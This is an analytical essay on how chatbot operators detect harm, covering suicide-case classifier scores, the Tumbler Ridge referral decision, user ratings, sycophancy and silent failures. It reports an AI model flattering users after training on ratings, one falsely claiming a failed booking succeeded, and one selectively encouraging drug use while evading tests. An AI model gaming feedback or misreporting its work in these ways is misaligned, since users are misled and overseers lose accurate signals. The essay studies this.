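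One alleged failure was in the classifier score itself. The last image he uploaded, hours before his death, showed preparations for suicide, but the complaint puts its self-harm score at 0%, so no threshold would have caught it. A system that considered the previous months might have, because the parents say he had already sent photographs of injuries, which ChatGPT recognised as injuries.

Raine and Raine put most of the blame on OpenAI's failure to arrange a decisive response when its systems detected danger. They say the systems detected it hundreds of times but never stopped a conversation with their son, although the company could block requests for copyrighted text. They also say that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed its model not to change the subject or leave the conversation when a user talked about suicide.

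OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors that predated his use of it, including several years of suicidal thoughts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, as PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* reported. That argument may matter in court, but it doesn't help evaluate a safety system meant to detect people using ChatGPT for those purposes.

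The counts of 377 flags and 100 referrals can both be correct. If so, the system kept responding with the same mild measure while the danger apparently grew. It is hard to defend a design in which the hundredth sign of suicidal intent has the same consequence as the first. We can't tell from the number of flags whether a stronger response would have saved him.

It is also unclear what anyone at OpenAI knew at the time. The complaint presents the scores as records the company's systems made during the conversations. But it attributes the last image's score to OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool outside developers can run on their own text and images. If the lawyers obtained any of the figures by running it on his chat history afterwards, those figures show only what the classifier could detect, not that the company had a warning and ignored it.

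Flags on the user's messages don't cover ChatGPT's answers, which are the subject of the gravest allegations, including that it offered to help write a suicide note. The parents count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by their son, but a message urging someone to call a helpline also mentions suicide, so these counts are weak evidence of how many answers were harmful. Identifying harmful answers would take a classifier that judged the answers themselves. OpenAI has also acknowledged cases in which "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*.

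### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old stepbrother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an education assistant before killing herself. Another 25 people were injured, according to WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

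In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not report it to the police. Its threshold for reporting was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (1News, 2026), and the company said it had not identified credible or imminent planning.

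Other sources describe a disagreement inside OpenAI. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the Canadian police. Edelson is the law firm suing OpenAI for many of the victims and for the Raine family. Complaints filed in September 2026 allege that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions did not prioritise safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). He also denied that Chris Lehane, the executive whom the suits hold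 responsible, was involved in the original decision.

Even by OpenAI's own description, the first signal worked, because the classifier picked out the account from among hundreds of millions and people read the conversations. The response failed, and DW reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised for the company's failure to alert the police. O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI would refer the same account if it were discovered today, because its criteria now allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a time.

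The old threshold's test of imminence was poorly suited to early warnings. A flag raised eight months before an attack is valuable because there is still time to act, but for the same reason it will often fail the test. The test suits an emergency line, where staff have to decide whether to send a car tonight. A family doctor or a local police officer might have used the same information differently.

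A second failure came after the ban, when the shooter opened another ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found the account only after the authorities had released her name. This was a failure of the signal, and the response to the first flag had helped cause it. Banning someone ends a conversation that the operator can see and gives the person a reason to start again somewhere the operator can't see. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, notes that she kept using ChatGPT through various accounts.

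This evidence doesn't prove that a referral would have prevented the attack, which depends on what the police would have found and done. The attack also doesn't show that the June decision was unreasonable on the evidence available then. Judging that decision requires knowing how many other accounts contained similar conversations and how many of their owners later hurt anyone. If one in ten did, failing to report them would be indefensible, but if only one in 100,000 did, the police might learn little from the referrals. O'Leary's letter doesn't include that rate or the number of additional accounts that would go to the police under the new criteria.

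OpenAI would find such a figure hard to produce because it seldom learns what its users do next. In both cases, information from outside the company linked the flags to the harm after the deaths. The Raines searched their son's devices, and OpenAI identified the shooter's second account using a name that had been made public. If a flagged user comes to no harm, or to harm that nobody connects with a chatbot, no one has a reason to search. In almost all the known cases, therefore, a disaster followed the flags, so these cases can't show how often similar flags are followed by no harm.

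### Privacy and over-reporting

Acting on more flags means that strangers read more private conversations. If OpenAI had a person spend five minutes on each of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, the work would take 100,000 hours, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers, even with a classifier that made no mistakes. A large company could afford this, but the loss of privacy is the bigger problem. Its staff would be reading what over a million people may have told nobody else, and with realistic false-positive rates they would also read the conversations of many others who were in no danger. Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert, says that AI lacks the nuanced understanding to recognise psychological distress but that human moderation would raise privacy concerns, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s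 Death*.

Reporting users to the police can harm them. Armed officers can endanger a suicidal person, and an innocent user may struggle to explain away a violent story. Users who expect to be reported may also stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to an unmonitored one, and the operator then loses both the signal and the chance to respond. According to Briefly, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. O'Leary's letter likewise presents referrals for violence as a balance between privacy and public safety.

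British Columbia rejects that defence in its own lawsuit over the shooting. The province argues that OpenAI already had the shooter's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI could therefore have made a report without breaking its promises to users, but the policy did not require one and so does not establish that the company had a duty to report.

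The privacy objection is much stronger against mass monitoring than against this particular referral. By the time OpenAI decided not to call the police, its software had scanned the conversations and its employees had read them, so most of the intrusion had already happened. The remaining decision was whether to tell the police about one person whose case had passed through several stages of review. The base-rate problem is mostly a reason not to act on raw flags. Each stage of review raises precision, so the number of false alarms at the first stage is a poor guide to how many innocent people would be referred to the police.

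Some responses fall between giving a user a helpline number and sending the police. OpenAI's parental alerts share only what a parent needs to keep a teenager safe, and in April 2026 the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user might need support. Because the adult chooses the contact, they have agreed to the intrusion in advance, which answers much of the privacy objection. This suits self-harm better than violence, though, because a violent user's contact may also be a target, and the first people killed in Tumbler Ridge were the shooter's own family.

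## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users

A rating is explicit feedback, so it exists only if the user chooses to give it, whereas a safety classifier can flag a conversation without the user doing anything. Many chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button beneath each answer, and the operator stores the user's choice with the answer. On Claude.ai, pressing either button also sends the full text of the conversation to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

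### Who rates, and how often

Few users rate a chatbot's answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. They sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of its answers, or 0.6%. Only 2% of conversations contained a rating, even though the sample left out people who had barely used the tool. Nam and colleagues think developers have little reason to interrupt their work to rate an answer.

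The share of messages that users rate varies between products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages on Meta AI receive a heart, which users add by pressing and holding a message. People who tried Meta's research chatbots rated a larger share, about 7% in the trial that *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes and just under 5% in the larger dataset behind *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Many of them had probably come to test the chatbot rather than to finish a task such as fixing a bug.

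At such rates, users will leave most dangerous answers unrated. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, a million answers include 100 dangerous ones, and at Google's rate users would rate fewer than one of them. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would still collect about 60 ratings of dangerous answers daily. That is enough to discover an unknown type of failure, if users recognise the danger and someone reads what they flagged.

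Estimating how often the chatbot fails is harder, because satisfied and dissatisfied users may not be equally likely to rate. Suppose 90% of answers are good, users rate 1% of the good answers and 3% of the bad ones, and every rating is accurate. Then 75% of the ratings are positive. If users later rate only 2% of the bad answers, the positive share rises to 82%, even though the answers are no better.

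### Errors that users can see

A thumbs-down is useful evidence about a particular answer. In the BlenderBot 3 trial, paid reviewers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. Users mostly objected to obvious faults. In the larger Meta dataset, about 86% of thumbs-down ratings were for messages that users called nonsensical or off topic, and only about 5% were for inappropriate ones.

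A user has to notice something wrong before pressing thumbs-down, and noticing it also makes harm less likely. For example, a tenant who sees that a chatbot has misread the notice period in a lease can correct the mistake, so the thumbs-down marks a near-miss. If the tenant doesn't see the mistake, they may press thumbs-up because the answer was quick and clear, then give notice too late. Hard-braking data have the same weakness, because a driver who never sees a danger doesn't brake hard to avoid it.

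Users can also mark down an answer that protected them. Nam and colleagues point out that a correct response may frustrate someone who doesn't understand it. At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which messages users would give a heart, and found that it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom respond warmly to a refusal. Removing some of these examples from the training data barely helped.

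Han and colleagues also compared new users' first-day ratings with whether those users were still using Meta AI in their second week. When the share of thumbs-down ratings was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 7% lower. This link is modest, and retention is a commercial outcome that is a poor measure of harm. For example, a user may come back every day after a chatbot has persuaded them that their family is spying on them.

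### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI used ratings to train an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and to decide whether to release it, then withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

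OpenAI had trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was OpenAI's early assessment, and it doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

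The new version generally did well in OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's. The metrics for such tests include thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured.

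Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

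OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other evidence, over that weekend, so feedback may have helped to expose the problem as well as to cause it. The company doesn't say whether this feedback was ratings or written complaints, or how much it mattered. OpenAI later committed to testing for sycophancy before launches and to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results are good.

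### Ratings as evidence and as a target

OpenAI's account describes two separate faults. When deciding to launch the update, the company treated ratings as evidence that it was good for users, which was a mistake because people can like answers that are bad for them. OpenAI also rewarded the model for earning good ratings, which would have been risky even if ratings had played no part in the launch decision.

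The second fault also makes the first one worse. Suppose that users who rate an answer press thumbs-up with these probabilities:

| | Blunt answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong | 40% | 75% |

At first all the answers are blunt and 90% are correct, so 67% of ratings are positive. If accuracy fell to 70%, positive ratings would fall to 61%, and the operator might notice. If the operator then trains the model to earn more thumbs-up, training may produce flattery first, because flattery requires only a change of tone, while a correct answer can require knowledge that the model lacks. Once every answer is flattering, 79.5% of ratings are positive at 90% accuracy and 78.5% at 70%. Ratings are much better than before, but the same loss of accuracy would now lower them by only one point instead of six. Economists call this effect Goodhart's law, which holds that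 a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

Han and colleagues observed something similar on a live product. They tested their model for predicting hearts on ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained directly to earn hearts. The model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts. They then trained two new versions to score highly on the model, while also rewarding helpfulness and safety. Hearts had a small weight in one version and three times that weight in the other.

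In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and 28% with the larger one. Helpfulness and safety scores fell with both weights, and helpfulness fell further with the larger one. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and too much optimisation produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is probably because users often leave a heart when they end a conversation on a good note. The prediction that hearts would increase was still correct, but an increase in hearts had become weaker evidence of a better answer.

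Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model on thumbs ratings from simulated users played by another model. In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the trained model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

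This kind of training keeps failures out of the ratings without making them less common, much as limiting how hard a shuttle can brake keeps hard stops out of its records without preventing collisions.

In another scenario, users described temptations such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users willing to reward the model for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in how they described themselves. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An A/B test that averaged over all users would barely show this behaviour. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it too, and adding safety training reduced it only a little.

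These results show what training on ratings can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens with real people. The researchers wrote the rules that made the simulated users reward bad advice, and they acknowledge that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. But even a user who isn't unusually gullible may have no way to see that a booking failed.

### Anthropic's disempowerment study

Evidence from real users comes from Anthropic, whose researchers compared ratings with an independent judgement of what had happened in the conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, first analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower a user in one of three ways:

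- **Distorted beliefs:** the user could come to believe something false, for instance because Claude confirms that colleagues are conspiring against them.
- **Distorted value judgments:** the user hands moral questions to Claude, such as whether they are a good person.
- **Distorted actions:** the user lets Claude make personal decisions, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude wrote.

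A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild and confirming a delusion as severe.

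| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

At the rate for beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

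The classifiers' errors make the severe rates uncertain. More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would also be within one level for every conversation that the human did not rate severe. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise.

They also searched for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred. Some users said Claude had revealed a conspiracy to them, then ended relationships or confronted the supposed plotters. Such distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Others sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say they regretted it. Such distorted actions appeared in 0.018%. The researchers found no such signs for value judgments in this sample. These rates are probably too low, because they exclude anyone who felt regret but never told Claude.

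### What users approved of

Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on 563,612 interactions that people had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, to see how users felt about such conversations. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher where the potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe, and this held for beliefs, value judgments and actions.

Where there were signs that disempowerment had occurred, users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The share was substantially lower among users whose value judgments or actions seemed to have been distorted. Someone who believes in an imaginary conspiracy thinks Claude helped them discover the truth, while someone who has sent a disastrous message to an ex-partner can see the result.

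Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised distorted actions by the user's stated regret, and people who say they regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. They recognised distorted beliefs partly by grateful remarks, which go with good ratings. The contrast is therefore weak evidence about people who acted on bad advice without saying how they felt. This objection applies less to the finding about potential, which doesn't depend on the user's verdict, although the classifier does take account of whether users accept what Claude tells them.

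This evidence has other weaknesses. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user might have approved of a well-written letter and ignored the questionable judgment that came before it. Users also chose whether to rate, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. The researchers found the same pattern across topics, so it probably isn't explained by people rating more generously when they discuss relationships. But a person who wants reassurance may both draw it out of Claude and give it a thumbs-up.

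The study's largest gap is that it didn't compare these answers with more balanced replies to the same questions. The same people might have rated the balanced replies even higher, so the study doesn't prove that users prefer disempowering answers. Ratings are still a poor warning sign for this kind of harm, because the study shows that users don't reliably give disempowering answers low ratings.

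The monthly share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025. Over roughly the same period, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also became more common among the rated conversations, especially after May 2025. An operator who watched only the ratings would have missed this increase and seen what looked like steady progress. Sharma and colleagues can't explain the increase. The kinds of people who gave ratings may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. Claude may also have made fewer basic errors, which would have raised the ratings and left personal conversations as a larger share of what people rated. Both trends could be real, since a chatbot can get better at coding while its personal advice gets worse.

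Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, which scores answers during training, would encourage disempowering ones. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick among them. Picking from more replies did not much change how common disempowering answers were. The model had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did not favor such answers as the raters apparently did. But it did not reliably select against them either, so a company can't assume that ordinary training will remove the problem.

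### The limits of a user's judgement

Ratings can reveal a harm if the user recognises and dislikes it before rating the answer. Such harms include many broken answers and some bad advice that the user has already tried. Ratings tend to hide errors that the user can't check and false beliefs that the user welcomes. They also leave out harm to other people. If Claude helps someone write a cruel message to a relative, the sender may give the response a thumbs-up, but the relative can't rate it.

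Operators could detect some of these harms by asking for a second rating a week later. A user who was delighted with a message on Monday may know by Friday that it ended a friendship, and Anthropic sees the gap between how people judge such conversations at the time and afterwards as a core part of the problem. A second rating would still miss people who never discover that they were misled, and probably many who stopped using the chatbot because of what happened.

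Good ratings are therefore no reason to skip reviewing personal conversations. An operator that reads only the answers users marked down will find nonsense and wrong dates, but it would also have to read conversations users liked to find a chatbot confirming someone's delusions. Classifiers like Anthropic's could help it choose which ones to read.

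## Abandoned sessions and other behaviour of chatbot users

Few users rate an answer, but nearly all of them do something after reading it. They may rephrase the question, correct a mistake, complain or stop writing. An operator can collect these behavioural signals from every conversation without asking for opinions. However, the same action can follow a good answer or a bad one.

| Signal | How software can detect it | Harmless explanation |
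|---|---|---|
| Leaving | No new message within a set time | The user has what they came for |
| Rephrasing | The new message resembles the previous one in wording or meaning | The user is trying out a variation |
| Correcting | A language model compares the message with the answer before it | The user had forgotten to mention a detail |
| Complaining | A list of keywords or a language model | The user is angry about something else |
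| Regenerating an answer | A log of button presses | The user wants more ideas to choose from |
| Asking for a human | Keywords or a button | The user never wanted a chatbot |

Regenerating is the easiest to record because the user presses a button. Software has to infer that a user has left from a period without messages, and the length of that period affects the count. Suppose someone asks how to unblock a sink, spends 40 minutes trying the advice and comes back to write that it didn't work. Software with a 30-minute limit records an abandoned session and then a new one, while software with a 24-hour limit records one session that contains a complaint.

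### Dissatisfaction in the next message

Angry words identify few frustrated users. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, studied 555 real conversations with an automated system that books appointments and transfers people to the right department. Three experts labelled each conversation as frustrated or not. The company's list of insults, swear words and other negative terms flagged only 1% of the frustrated conversations and none of the others. People more often showed frustration by repeating themselves. For example, someone who can come only after 6 p.m. may turn down several earlier slots without being rude.

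OpenAI's GPT-4o did much better when it read the whole conversation along with a description of the task. It flagged 96% of the frustrated conversations and 17% of the calm ones. About a third of the conversations were frustrated, so 74% of its flags were correct. In a service where only one in 100 conversations was frustrated, the same error rates would mean that about 5% of its flags were correct.

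Those labels came from outside observers. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Methods had to recognise these answers, mostly from the user's next message. The best method scored 33.2%, where random guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection 100%. The dataset is small, and judging one message is harder than judging a whole conversation, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that agrees with observers about who sounds frustrated may be much worse at telling who is dissatisfied.

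One of the dissatisfied users asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and replied to the answer with just "SHORTER". Comparing each message with the user's previous one helped some methods detect such replies, perhaps because a sudden change in style can indicate dissatisfaction that the words alone don't show.

Follow-up messages can also show what was wrong with an answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled each one as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. More than half of the messages later in a conversation contained feedback, most of it negative. But the negative feedback included ordinary requests, such as asking the chatbot to label the axis of a graph. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, detected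 36% of the messages that contained feedback when it was given whole conversations, and 61% of its detections were correct.

Praise wasn't a reliable sign of a good answer either. Requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found that people tended to praise a chatbot for complying with an inappropriate request. Some praised it to encourage further harmful answers. An operator who counted every thank-you as a success would include these conversations, along with those of the happy but deluded users in Anthropic's disempowerment study.

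Complaints that users make outside the conversation mostly concern faults they can see. *AI Healthcare Chatbots as Information Infrastructure* (Hassan, Yener and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 15,000 reviews of 59 health chatbot apps and found recurring problems with unreliable access, the quality of the interaction, and billing and customer support. Wrong medical advice was not a separate category, but this may only mean that patients seldom recognise it.

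### Good abandonment

Long before chatbots, search engine engineers had to judge whether users who gave no feedback had found what they wanted. They treated a click on a result as a sign of success and a search without a click as a failure. In 2009, three Google researchers described an exception they called good abandonment, in which someone leaves because the results page has already answered the question. For example, a person who searches for "1 USD in GBP" and sees the exchange rate has no reason to click.

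In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) sampled searches after which the user clicked nothing and did not search again for 24 hours. They judged from the wording of each search whether an ideal results page could have answered it. The share that could have been answered ranged from 19% for computers in Japan to 55% for phones in the United States. These are upper limits, because the actual page often fell short of the ideal. When they checked the real pages, they found at least a possible answer for 56% of such searches on computers and 70% on phones.

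In a later Microsoft study, *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges reviewed video recordings of search sessions, some of which included answers written by a language model. They judged that 53% of 1,895 abandoned searches had succeeded and that 6.5% of 5,009 searches with a click had failed. The researchers deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these are not the rates for all searches. The judges inferred success from the recordings and did not ask the users.

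Hwang and colleagues then trained a model to make the same judgement from data that a search engine can collect automatically. The model treated a search as more likely to have succeeded if the user read the results page without scrolling far down or rephrasing the search. Its balanced accuracy on abandoned searches was 0.68. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures classified correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. An older rule for abandoned searches scored 0.45.

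People also leave because something interrupts them or because they were only browsing, as *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) notes. Leaving is even harder to interpret with a chatbot than with a search engine. A successful web search often ends in a click, but a chatbot usually gives its answer in the conversation itself, so a satisfied user may leave without doing anything else.

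### The invisible-failures study

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) is the largest study of what happens in silent conversations. It used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Potts and Sudhof kept the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and conversations labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random.

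Language models did the annotation in two stages. Three models tagged each turn with signals from a list of 63, such as "user expresses frustration" or "factual error". Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the tags, without seeing the conversation, and judged whether a failure had occurred. A failure counted as visible if the user reacted to it, invisible if the user gave no overt reaction, and mixed if the user reacted to some problems and missed others.

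| Outcome | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible failure | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Any failure | 62,557 | 100% |

An operator who watched only for complaints and corrections would therefore miss about four-fifths of the failed conversations. Claude also sorted the invisible failures into types, and a conversation could belong to several. The three most common were these:

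- **The walkaway:** the user's goal is still unmet, and the user stops writing without saying that anything is wrong.
- **The silent mismatch:** the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question, and neither side mentions it. For example, a tenant asks whether a fee is legal and gets an explanation of how landlords calculate it.
- **The confidence trap:** the chatbot states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it.

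Each of these was more common than visible failure. The rarer types include the death spiral, in which the chatbot keeps repeating an answer the user has already corrected, and the drift, in which the conversation moves away from the user's goal. Only ten conversations fell into the category for unexplained failures.

Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, probably because code that doesn't run is hard to overlook. The confidence trap was more typical of subjects that depend on factual knowledge. It is also the type of failure closest to a near-miss, since a user given a wrong drug dose may or may not act on it. Many other failures were quality problems, such as giving more than the user requested or answering an unclear request without first asking what it meant. The 79% is therefore a share of disappointing or faulty conversations, and Potts and Sudhof did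 not investigate how many led to harm.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Using models as annotators was reasonable because, as Potts and Sudhof point out, a person might need hours of research to check one answer about computer code or an obscure subject. But the labels depend heavily on the two-stage method. Potts and Sudhof measured agreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the walkaway, kappa was 0.81 when both models read the reports of tags, but only 0.16 when they read the conversations themselves. Two annotators who read the same short summary have less to disagree about, so the higher figure doesn't show that the label is right. The published agreement figures also compare models with each other, not with people.

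A larger problem is that 63% of the conversations contained only one message from the user. A user who never writes again cannot complain in the conversation, so nearly any failure there will be invisible to the operator. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. The failures in single-message conversations are weak evidence that users did not notice them, because a user may have seen at once that the answer was useless and gone elsewhere.

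The answers were also old, so Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models fail in the same way. They gave the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The original answers had failed 41.7% of the time, and each new model failed less than 10% of the time. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, with much the same mix of types.

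The drop is large enough to be convincing evidence that failures fell, but its size is less certain. Opus was partly grading its own work, and a model that makes a false claim in an answer may also fail to flag that claim when checking. The researchers acknowledge that their method may have succeeded partly because the annotators were much more capable than the models they judged.

The persistence of invisible failures means much less, because no user read the new answers or could react to them. The re-run can show that current models still make plausible-looking mistakes, but not how often people would have noticed them. Measuring that would require conversations between real users and current models.

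Potts and Sudhof removed adversarial and explicit conversations, which gave them a cleaner picture of everyday use but excluded some of the conversations most likely to involve danger. People who know that strangers will read what they write may also withhold their most private problems.

### How often leaving means failure

It would be easy to conclude from the number of walkaways that a user who leaves without a word has probably had a bad experience. But Claude gave that label only to conversations it had already judged to be failures. The study therefore shows how often failures end in silence. An operator who sees a silent exit needs to know how often silence means failure, and that can be a very different number. An invented service with 10,000 conversations illustrates the gap:

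| | User leaves without comment | User comments before leaving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot failed | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| The chatbot succeeded | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Total | 8,800 | 1,200 | 10,000 |

Here 70% of failed conversations end with the user leaving silently, but only 8% of silent exits follow a failure. Since 10% of all conversations failed, a conversation that ends in a silent exit is slightly less likely than average to have failed.

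A silent exit is informative only if it is more likely after a failure than after a success. Suppose the same service books appointments, and all but 900 of the 9,000 successful conversations end with a confirmed booking. Users would then leave 1,600 conversations without a booking or a comment, and 700 of those, or 44%, would be failures. Abandonment is a better signal for a chatbot with a definite task than for one that answers any question, because completing the task leaves a record.

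An operator of a general chatbot could estimate the missing number by having reviewers judge a random sample of silent exits, as Microsoft did for searches. The sample would have to include conversations that seemed to go well, because any confidence traps would be among them. The reviewers could judge the answer, but they wouldn't know whether the user had believed it.

### Users who stay

Microsoft's researchers checked their measure of success partly against the number of sessions per user, assuming that people come back to a search engine that works. That assumption is riskier for a chatbot, because people who are becoming dependent on it also come back. The warning sign of dependence is a user who stays too long or can't stop.

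*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to a text chatbot or one of two voice chatbots, and to conversations about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

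Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. This held after Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's earlier scores. But the participants chose how long to talk, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra time caused the harm. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The experiment also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

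Prediction matters more than cause for a warning system, so a long session could identify people who need help even if loneliness caused the session. A harder problem is that the experiment provides little evidence about the extreme use an operator would most want to detect. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The data therefore cannot show what happens to people who would trigger an alarm set at three hours a day.

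Time spent also means different things in different products. Participants with the more expressive voice chatbot averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so ranking the chatbots by time alone would have made text look safest. Among participants who spent the same amount of time, however, the voice users were less dependent than the text users, although this advantage faded with longer daily use.

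Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, seem to help and harm some users at once. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study of these chatbots that found a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness than other users but more problematic use. Their long sessions and frequent returns would look like success on most product dashboards.

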